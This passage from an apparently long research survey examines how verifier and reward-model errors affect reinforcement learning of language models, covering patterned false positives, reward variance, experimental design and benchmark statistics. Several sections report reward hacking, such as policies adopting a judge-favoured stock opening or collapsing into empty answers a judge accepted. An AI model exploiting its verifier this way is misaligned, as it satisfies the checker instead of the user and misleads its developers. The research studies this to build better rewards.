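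False positives that followed a pattern did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, nearly every answer passed by about step 50 and progress stalled. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word tended to accompany ordinary, sound working, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. When the word tended to accompany an unreliable way of working, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models adopted the whole style of answer that went with the word, as well as the word itself.

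Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to answers containing the trigger. A positive value means that these answers are better than average. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers. Triggers with a positive value led to a plateau, even the rare ones, which spread along with the correct answers. Triggers with a negative value led to collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare.

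A lower error rate did not guarantee better models. The researchers changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. The new version made fewer mistakes at the start and had a better initial J, but it trained worse models, probably because it led them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

When a perfect verifier was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

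### How often real verifiers make such errors

Egashira and colleagues designed their faults by hand, so their study shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. Gupta and Joshi looked for the same pattern across their 58 studies. They conclude that the structure of an error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how severe that outcome is.

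Language-model judges have produced some clear failures. One judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock opening, and the policy trained against it ended up starting 94% of its answers that way. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Real false positives can also do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that let some faulty programs through. The leaks raised the reward during training but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and the share of false positives didn't grow. Nearly half of the reward from the leaks still went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify beforehand. The policy seems to have had no simple, general way to trigger the errors.

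The distinction matters for hard and soft constraints because rules and judges tend to err in opposite directions. On one mathematics benchmark in the survey, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If instruction following is similar, rewards for soft constraints are easier to exploit than rewards for hard ones. Exceptions exist in both directions. For example, a rule that checks only a proxy for what the user wants can be easy to exploit.

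Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that this evidence is limited. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. No equation like Rad and colleagues' exists for errors that a policy can trigger. The assumption that errors within a group are independent is also doubtful. According to the survey, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompts.

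### An accurate reward can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn slowly even from a reward that puts every answer in the right order. Suppose a preference model gives a polite summary 0.51 and a rude one 0.50. Its accuracy is perfect, but the policy gains almost no reward by becoming polite. How fast the policy learns depends on the reward variance, meaning how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to write.

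The first theorem gives a minimum for the time it takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. It applies to both the true reward and the one used in training. The second theorem states that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer much higher than all others. The third theorem states that the best reward model can differ between policies, because a reward may separate one policy's typical answers well and another's hardly at all.

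Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as the true reward and trained five weaker reward models on its preferences. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, and used each of the six to train the language model Pythia-2.8B. The squeezed reward had an accuracy of 100%, meaning that it ranked every pair of the policy's own answers correctly, and a variance of 0.11. The other five had accuracies of 59% to 66% and variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but training on any of them raised the true reward faster. Across the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

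Accuracy mattered more as training went on. In the first couple of passes, training with one of the weaker reward models worked better than training with the true reward. With longer training, though, the weaker models stopped helping sooner and sometimes began to do harm. In a separate test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

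GRPO avoids part of this problem because it divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. The algorithm in Razin and colleagues' main experiment does not do this. But spread still matters under GRPO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation within groups, and this rule predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

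With pass-or-fail rewards, the spread in rewards within a group disappears when every answer passes or every answer fails. Suppose a request has five constraints and the policy independently meets each one half the time. Only about 3% of answers meet all five. If the reward multiplies the verdicts, 78% of groups of eight contain no passing answer, and the policy learns nothing from them, even with a perfect judge. Averaging the verdicts instead gives nearly every group some spread.

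Partial credit can also fail, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show for instruction following in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests that each carried the same two constraints from IFBench. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward taught it both. According to their theory, half-right answers are more common at first, so they receive most of the reinforcement and crowd out the rare answers that are fully right. When the model met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The verdicts on each constraint were always correct, so these differences came entirely from how the reward combined them.

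### From learning speed to new instructions

These results all concern how fast a policy learns what the reward scores, not whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of instruction. Some of the models rule out any carryover by assumption. Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a separate problem with its own probabilities, and in two of Razin and colleagues' three theorems, each answer to each prompt has its own adjustable parameter. In both cases, training on one prompt has no effect on any other. Real networks share parameters between prompts, which is how Qwen2.5-3B improved on held-out programming problems, but those problems were of the same kind it had trained on.

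Two pieces of theory suggest how wider transfer could happen. In the model that Shang and colleagues use, answers have features, and rewarding one answer also makes answers with similar features more likely, though their analysis covers only a single prompt. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, adapt the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely the trait is associated with success. They find that the adapted equation closely tracks how traits outside the reward change under GRPO. If answers that meet a word limit also tend to show a careful reading of the request, training on word limits could make the policy read more carefully in general. If those answers tend to be bland and formulaic, the same training could spread blandness instead, even with the same J.

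The theory of random errors is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. If noise changes only the speed of training, a policy trained with a noisier judge follows the same path as one trained with a more accurate judge, only more slowly. Given enough steps, it should reach the same ability on both new and familiar constraints. A more accurate reward would have a lasting advantage in generalisation only if something else were at work, such as a strong penalty for leaving the starting policy, or false positives that teach the policy to satisfy the judge instead of the user. With a fixed training budget, a more accurate reward could also give better results simply because the policy gets further along the same path.

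## What evidence would support or refute a causal link

An experiment that varies only the accuracy of the reward can show whether a more accurate reward causes better instruction following. Comparisons of published models don't isolate this effect, because developers who switch to a better judge often change the data and the training recipe too.

### Changing the accuracy and nothing else

To test for a causal link, a researcher can train copies of the same starting policy with rewards of different accuracy, keeping the prompts, constraints, algorithm and number of training steps the same.

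Researchers can vary the accuracy by starting from correct verdicts and flipping some of them at random. Rule checkers give nearly perfect verdicts for hard constraints, so flipping each verdict with probability $f$ sets J almost exactly to $1-2f$. However, random flips do less harm than the patterned errors of a real judge, and their effect depends on how the researcher applies them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the verdicts of whole groups at rates of up to 15% lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

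Real judges make realistic errors, but they differ from one another in more than accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of several sizes and reports the best chat scores with the largest, at 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model also led the policy to write longer answers, so the difference in scores could come from accuracy, length bias or something else that changes with size. Pan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same judge in two ways, with separate calls and with whole lists.

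The experiment needs at least three levels of accuracy, because a quirk of one run can easily produce a gap between two levels but is less likely to produce an ordered series. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. A program could work out exactly which facts determined each decision, and the reward compared these with the facts the model cited. The researchers then added random errors to how the reward read each fact. The model scored 0.731 before training and an average of 0.871 after training with the exact reward. After training with 5%, 15% and 30% noise, it scored 0.821, 0.678 and 0.641.

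The weak claim predicts this order, but the two runs with the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905, so the single run at 0.821 is hardly distinguishable from them. Effect sizes also depended on the set-up. Another faulty reward, which ignored padding in the explanations, lowered the score by 0.218 in the original experiments and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs with different software and models.

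To support the strong claim, experiments must also test things that no reward scored, and report separate results for new hard constraints, soft constraints, answer quality and unrelated skills. The evaluator must be independent of the training judge. It could be rule checkers not used in training, a judge from another model family or, for a sample of answers, people.

If runs with more accurate rewards generalise better after the same number of steps, accuracy may have improved generalisation itself or only sped up training. A researcher can separate the two by plotting each checkpoint's score on new constraint types against its score on the trained ones. If runs with accurate and noisy rewards follow the same curve, accuracy only sped up training. If the runs with accurate rewards lie higher, they generalise better for the same progress. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison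 because it matches runs by their scores on the trained constraints, which the reward itself affects.

### What would refute each claim

The weak claim fails if a large increase in J leaves compliance with the trained constraints unchanged. A small experiment will often find no significant difference even when a real one exists, so the researcher should state in advance the smallest gain that would matter, say 2 points, and count the claim as refuted only if the confidence interval excludes gains that large.

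A null result also applies only to the training that produced it. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets a good example by specifying before its main runs that a null would mean "no detectable gain at the preregistered scale", which was 60 steps at one learning rate.

The strong claim fails if the more accurate reward improves the trained constraints but not the others. If neither improves, the experiment provides little evidence about the strong claim, since there was no improvement to carry over. The claim can also hold for some kinds of new constraint and fail for others, for example if accurate word-count rewards help with new formatting rules but not with tone. If the gain on new constraints disappears when runs are compared at equal progress on the trained ones, accuracy is useful on a fixed training budget but has no effect of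 its own on generalisation.

A positive result also needs a control run with random rewards. Random rewards have sometimes raised Qwen models' scores, so a gain over the starting policy doesn't show that the verdicts caused it.

### A preregistered test of leaky code tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes close to this standard, although its subject is programming. In it, Chuyifei Zhang asked whether unit tests that accept some faulty programs harm the models trained on them. Zhang preregistered the study, writing down the hypotheses and the main analysis before seeing the results.

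The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. In one version, the model was rewarded when its program passed MBPP's own tests, about three per problem, which are leaky in that they let some wrong programs pass. In the other, the program had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both versions used the same problems, settings and random seeds, and each ran five times for 400 steps of GRPO. Under the plan, the leaky tests could count as harmless if they lowered scores on new problems by less than 1.5 points.

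During training, runs with leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward than runs with stricter tests. On 292 problems outside the training set, the runs with stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The average effect also stayed within the margin in two other model families.

The margin of 1.5 points was generous, because both versions gained only about 2 points on the new problems and a loss that large would have erased most of the gain. The interval is more informative, as it makes a loss of more than about a third of the gain unlikely. The evaluator was also not fully independent, since the new problems used the same kind of tests as the stricter reward. But any resulting bias probably favoured the stricter reward, which makes the small gap more convincing.

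The study labels each finding as confirmatory, meaning planned in advance, or exploratory. The distinction matters because an exploratory result may not hold up elsewhere. On the 47 new problems whose original tests leaked, for example, the stricter reward led by 1.60 points, but in the second model family it trailed by 1.39 points on such problems. The study also reports that two planned checks of its method for labelling faulty programs failed, after which the audit covered all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs instead of a sample.

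The design compares only two rewards, and its new problems are all programming problems. Testing the strong claim would require more levels of reward precision, to show whether instruction following keeps improving as precision increases, and new problems outside programming.

### Other explanations for a gain

In less controlled comparisons, a confound (something else that differs between the runs) can look like an effect of accuracy.

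The type of constraint is an obvious possible confounder. Rules are usually more accurate than judges, so the most accurate rewards tend to be for hard constraints. A policy trained on word counts may beat one trained on tone because word counts are better training material, regardless of how accurate the reward is. If so, it will keep its advantage even when the researcher corrupts the word-count checker until the checker's J matches the judge's.

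Developers can also raise the reward's accuracy by dropping prompts with unreliable verdicts, which changes the amount of data and probably its difficulty. If this explains the model's improvement, the noisy reward will do just as well on the reduced set. The number of useful updates can differ too, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. Arunkumar and colleagues found no signal on 137 of 150 steps with a reward that checked only the final decision, compared with 11 and 24 steps in the two runs with the exact reward. Researchers can detect this difference by logging the steps without a signal.

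Changing from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward is another possible explanation. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares the two directly on the instruction-following benchmark MulDimIF, with three runs of each. The initial model satisfied 57.3% of requests in full. Training raised this to 88.3% with the all-or-nothing reward and 89.1% with partial credit, a gap smaller than the partial-credit runs' standard deviation of 1.0. On the hardest requests, the gap was 2.6 points, though the runs also varied more. The choice can matter far more. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, only one of the two forms taught both constraints. If a gap in results changes with the number of constraints per request, the form of the reward may be contributing to it.

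The judge and the policy may also come from the same model family. *RewardBench 2* (2025) identifies this as an important factor in how well a reward model works in training. If one judge does better only for this reason, its lead should shrink or reverse when the policy comes from another family.

Finally, the benchmark may reuse the training checker. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on IFEval's 25 constraint types led directly to high IFEval scores, but the number of those types in the training data had much less effect on IFBench scores. For soft constraints, the equivalent mistake is using the training judge to grade the benchmark. The gain then shrinks when a different judge or a group of people grades the responses.

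### A design that separates accuracy, variety and coverage

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors, so the researcher can estimate each factor's effect separately. Suppose every run uses 10,000 prompts with two hard constraints each. The constraints come from the 29 types that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training, which overlap with neither IFEval nor IFBench. The reward always averages its verdicts. The factors are as follows.

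- Accuracy: the researcher flips the rule checkers' verdicts with a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.35, giving a J of 1, 0.6 or 0.3.
- Variety: the prompts use either 5 constraint types or 25. Each repetition draws a different set of five, since the result could otherwise depend on which five the researcher happened to pick.
- Coverage: the reward checks either the two constraints alone or also whether the answer does the task. A strong judge supplies the extra verdict, which the researcher leaves unflipped.

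This makes 12 combinations. With five runs of each, the experiment needs 60 runs per model family.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does accuracy help with trained constraints? | J of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, tested on new prompts with the trained types |
| Does the benefit carry over? | The same runs, tested on IFBench, soft constraints and mathematics |
| Does variety help with new constraints? | 25 types against 5 at the same J, tested on IFBench |
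| Is accuracy worth more than variety? | 5 types with a J of 1 against 25 types with a J of 0.6, tested on IFBench |
| Does accuracy matter more when variety is high? | The effect of J with 25 types minus its effect with 5 |
| Can accuracy make up for poor coverage? | Constraints alone with a J of 1 against constraints plus task with a J of 0.6, tested on answer quality |

Comparing accuracy with variety is relevant to the dispute between Zeng and colleagues and Pyatkin and colleagues. The result could reverse if the noisier reward had a J of 0.3 instead of 0.6. The comparison is therefore most useful when a developer could spend about the same money on either option, for example on a better judge or on 20 more checkers.

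Two additional sets of runs would make the design more realistic. The first would have a J of 0 and serve as the random-reward control. In the second, J would start at 0.6, but the reward would wrongly accept answers with a recognisable feature, such as a stock opening. These runs would show whether results from random flips also apply to errors that the policy can exploit.

### How large a difference the benchmarks can detect

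Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of those it could have contained. If a policy passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score near 30% on IFBench's 300 prompts has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of about ±5.2 points. A score near 50% on CFBench's 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% interval of ±3.1. If two policies answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be $\sqrt2$ times as large, so the gap would have to exceed about 7.3 points on IFBench or 4.4 on CFBench to be significant at the 5% level.

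When both policies answer the same prompts, a paired comparison removes much of this noise. Suppose policy A passes 90 of IFBench's prompts and policy B passes 105, a gap of 5 points. B passes 25 prompts that A fails, and A passes 10 that B fails. The other 265 prompts, where they agree, contribute nothing to the gap. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.8 for separate sets of prompts, so the same gap is now 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.3. In general,

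$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' results on individual prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, the standard error of the gap equals that of a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this to be a good rule of thumb for many benchmarks. On IFBench, it means that a true gap of about 7.4 points is needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

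Sampling several answers per prompt helps too, because a policy may pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing reduces the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and averaging over many answers reduces it further, to between 2 and 4. Repeated sampling is most needed on small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated evaluations of the same model on mathematics benchmarks.

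These figures are optimistic for the strong claim, which is about new *types* of constraint. IFBench has 58 types, with about five prompts each, and results on prompts of the same type are probably correlated. Miller found that ignoring such clusters can make the estimated standard error three times too small. If the correlation within a type were 0.3, the standard error on IFBench would be about 4.0 points instead of 2.6.

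Pairing and averaging measure the difference between two trained policies, but the claim is about the rewards used to train them. Training again with the same reward but a new random seed produces a different policy, because the seed changes the order of the prompts and which answers the policy samples. *SD-Search* (2026) reports standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.8 points across five training seeds on a test of 125 questions, and 0.6 to 1.0 on tests with more than 3,000 questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one fine-tuning recipe differed by as much as 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe.

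With $S$ runs per reward, the standard error of the gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{prompts}}$ the paired error from the choice of prompts. If both are 2 points, one run per reward gives a standard error of 3.5 points and five runs give 2.4. More runs can never bring it below 2.0, so beyond that point the researcher needs more prompts. Five pairs of runs are also few for a statistical test. Even if the accurate reward wins all five, an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.031.

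The researcher should choose the main outcome in advance, because benchmarks offer many. For CFBench, Zhang and colleagues report the share of constraints met, the share of requests met in full and a score that gives priority to the most important requirements. They report each measure for the easy half, the hard half and the whole set, so a researcher who looks at all nine numbers has nine chances of finding a significant gap by luck.

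### What an experiment should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on their survey. Its most important item for this question is the verifier's two error rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. In a toy problem from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the true reward rose, then fell as the reward model lost accuracy.

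Suppose two judges begin with J values of 0.9 and 0.6 but both end at 0.5. The policies they trained might then finish with similar scores, even if judge accuracy has a large effect. Someone who knew only the initial J values could mistake the similar scores for a refutation of the causal link.

Under the protocol, researchers also report a more trustworthy reward alongside the one used in training, so that readers can see where the two diverge. They should name the evaluation grader separately from the training verifier and report results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one. The protocol also includes several seeds, more than one model family, random-reward baselines, and benchmarks released after the model's training data were collected.

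Studies of instruction following should also report J for each type of constraint and for the combined reward, along with the parts of the request that the reward doesn't check. A single average could hide the fact that a judge is reliable on length but nearly useless on tone.

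## Whether accuracy scores predict the trained model's performance

Controlled training runs are expensive, so developers often choose a reward by its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled answers. This accuracy is a good guide to how well the reward picks among finished answers, but a much weaker guide to how well a policy trained on that reward will perform, especially when the rewards being compared are all fairly accurate.

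### Picking answers and training on them

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a request and the reward selects the one it scores highest. The model doesn't change. If the reward ranks the best answer first, the size of its lead and any mistakes in ordering the other answers don't matter. In training, every score affects the model, which then writes different answers, so a scoring error that was rare at the start can become common.

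Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the two uses in an artificial setting. Because people can't judge every answer a policy writes, the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the truth. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then paired each model, as the truth, with each of the other nine, as an imperfect reward, which gave 90 pairs.

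For each pair, they measured how often the imperfect reward agreed with the true one about which of two answers was better. The answers came from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. They then optimised a policy against each reward and calculated

$$\frac{\text{true gain from optimising the imperfect reward}}{\text{true gain from optimising the true reward}}$$

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. Rewards with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

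The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent pairs would be. The reward models also shared a starting point and differed mainly in label noise, whereas those used in practice differ in many more ways.

### Best-of-N results

*RewardBench 2* tested the link on a larger scale. Most of its questions offer one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from a version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, that had learned only from example answers. Across seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and chat, the average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on *RewardBench 2*.

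The correlation was lower for IFEval, the only one of the seven benchmarks devoted to hard constraints. IFEval results also correlated less with results on the other tasks, so recognising whether a constraint is met may be a partly separate skill from recognising a good answer.

IF-RewardBench, the benchmark of instruction-following judges described earlier, provides more relevant evidence. Wen, Niu and colleagues collected 300 new instructions from an online chat platform and had one of 16 models write eight answers to each. Annotators checked every answer against every constraint. Fifteen judges then chose the best of the eight answers, and each judge's score was the share of constraints that its chosen answers met.

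The researchers compared the judges' results with their benchmark scores using Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when the judge with the higher benchmark score always picks better answers and −1 when it always picks worse ones. IF-RewardBench had a clearly higher positive correlation than the older benchmarks, including LLMBar and the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2.

Part of that advantage probably arises because the test is close to a repeat of the benchmark on new data. The 300 new instructions went through the same annotation procedure, and the answers came from the same group of models. A developer who wants a judge for picking answers can still rely on the benchmark. But the researchers didn't train any policies with the 15 judges, so the result doesn't show which judge would make the best reward.

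### The weaker link to training

*RewardBench 2* also reports results from training Tulu 3 8B with PPO using 17 reward models, averaged over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy and prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
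| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 and 67.1 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Weak model 1 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Weak model 2 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Weak model 3 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The three weak models learned from deliberately flipped preferences, and their results fit the theory of random errors well. The one that scored close to chance barely changed the policy's performance. The one that scored far below chance, and so mostly ranked wrong answers higher, made the policy much worse.

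Among the nine matched models, accuracy made almost no difference to how well the trained policies performed. The models' benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the correlation between accuracy and policy performance was slightly negative, at −0.26. Each result is for the best checkpoint across several training settings. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later decline and may make the rewards look more alike than they were.

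The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best of the 17 at picking answers, but training with them raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the matched models. *RewardBench 2* attributes the difference to lineage, the series of models from which the policy and the reward model descend. The mismatch was fairly small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, and it is unclear why it had such a large effect. The lineage effect is a reason to do a trial run before choosing a reward model from the top of a leaderboard.

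The positive correlation between the benchmark score and the result of training depends on the three weak models. The correlation is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without those three.

Verifiers for questions with known answers show a similar pattern. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule checker for mathematics raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points. Accuracy therefore seems most useful for ruling out bad rewards.

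### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two judges can be equally accurate and still reward different things. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read two answers, write out their reasons and then name the better answer. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better answer is comforting while the worse one is clinical. The judge picks the comforting answer because it has a bulleted list. The verdict counts as correct, but a policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

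Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers. They were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each judge supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy, and the measured reward rose in both runs. On independent benchmarks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

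To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues built a score that also takes the judge's reasons into account. It works as follows:

1. Gemini-3-Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair, based on the benchmark's label for the better answer or, for HelpSteer3, on the annotators' own comments.
2. The judge under test gives its reasons and its verdict.
3. Gemini-3-Pro picks out the decisive points in the reference explanation and checks whether the judge's reasons include them.
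4. The judge gets credit for the pair only if its verdict is correct and its reasons match.

If $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $S$ is the share of its correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reasons, the new score is

$$F = A\,(1-S)$$

For Qwen3-14B, $S$ was 40.0%, which gives an $F$ of 44.5%. For RRM-32B, $S$ was 59.0% and $F$ only 30.6%.

On HelpSteer3, accuracy correlated at 0.366 with the average performance of the trained policies, and $F$ correlated at 0.947. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.382 and 0.220 for accuracy and 0.924 and 0.963 for $F$.

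The contrast is uncertain because it rests on only seven judges. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.366 runs from about −0.53 to 0.88, and the interval for 0.947 runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. Much of the contrast also comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Among the other six, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for $F$. RRM-32B had a serious fault that its accuracy score didn't reveal, but one example can't establish how often this happens.

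The outcome was also an average over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding, chat and instruction following, and most of the improvement came from chat. On IFBench, which tests new hard constraints, the untrained policy scored 32.0, and only one of the six policies with listed results did better. Across those six, IFBench scores had a correlation of about −0.36 with $F$. Sound reasons may well make a judge a better reward for general chat, but these results give no evidence that they help a policy follow new kinds of constraint.

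### A less accurate judge that trained better instruction followers

Sometimes the less accurate reward trains the better policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a checklist judge with two trained preference models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM. For each request, a language model wrote yes-or-no questions and gave each one a weight. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the answer from 0 to 100 on every question, with help from a short program when the question could be checked by one. The reward was the weighted average of these scores.

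The researchers used each of the three rewards to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on requests from the same collection of real conversations. The policy wrote two answers to each request, and they used the reward to choose the better one. They then kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

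| Reward | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench, reasoning | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-27B | 89.9 | 98.1 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 97.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Checklist | 80.7 | 88.5 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The first two columns of numbers show the reward's accuracy, and the other four show the trained policy's results. IFEval and FollowBench count requests met in full, InFoBench counts individual requirements met, and AlpacaEval compares general chat answers, correcting for length.

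The checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork-27B in both categories, and less accurate than ArmoRM in reasoning. Training with it still produced the best policy on all three benchmarks that test constraints. Its lead was clearest on FollowBench, especially on content constraints, where the share of requests met in full rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. Training with Skywork-27B lowered that share to 52.8%. On IFEval, the checklist mainly avoided the losses that the preference models caused. Skywork-27B produced the best policy for general chat.

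RewardBench tests whether a reward matches broad judgements about chat, safety and reasoning. A preference model can do well on it even if its scores depend little on whether a response keeps to a word limit. The checklist judge may have been the most accurate of the three at checking constraints, which RewardBench hardly measures. If so, the result is compatible with the weak claim, and the mistake would be to choose a reward for instruction following by its accuracy on other tasks.

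The checklists used for training were also written differently from those tested on RewardBench. For training, the checklist writer was given several answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail, but for the RewardBench test it was given no answers from other models. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained a policy with checklists written from the request alone, it scored 69.5 on IFEval, 72.8 on FollowBench and 84.3 on InFoBench. It still beat both preference models on FollowBench and InFoBench, though its lead on FollowBench was smaller than the full method's, and it fell slightly behind ArmoRM on IFEval. Part of the full method's lead therefore came from better checklists, whose accuracy nobody had measured.

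Every checklist also included a general requirement to address the request directly in a suitable tone. The researchers added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The rewards therefore differed in coverage as well as accuracy.

DPO is also a less demanding test of a reward than GRPO. In DPO, the reward only compares answers from the starting policy, so the policy can't find new errors in the reward during training and exploit them. The checklist judge might do less well in a long GRPO run.

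### Why the correlations are weak

A narrow range of accuracies makes any correlation smaller. The seven judges in the R-Align comparison all had accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Suppose accuracy and training results have a correlation of $r$ across all rewards, and a study includes only rewards whose accuracies spread $u$ times as widely. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the study should expect a correlation of

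$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If accuracy and the trained model's performance have a correlation of $r = 0.8$ across all reward models, the correlation would be only 0.32 within a group whose accuracy scores have a quarter of the full standard deviation ($u = 0.25$). Measurement error lowers it further. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is large when the scores being compared span only three points.

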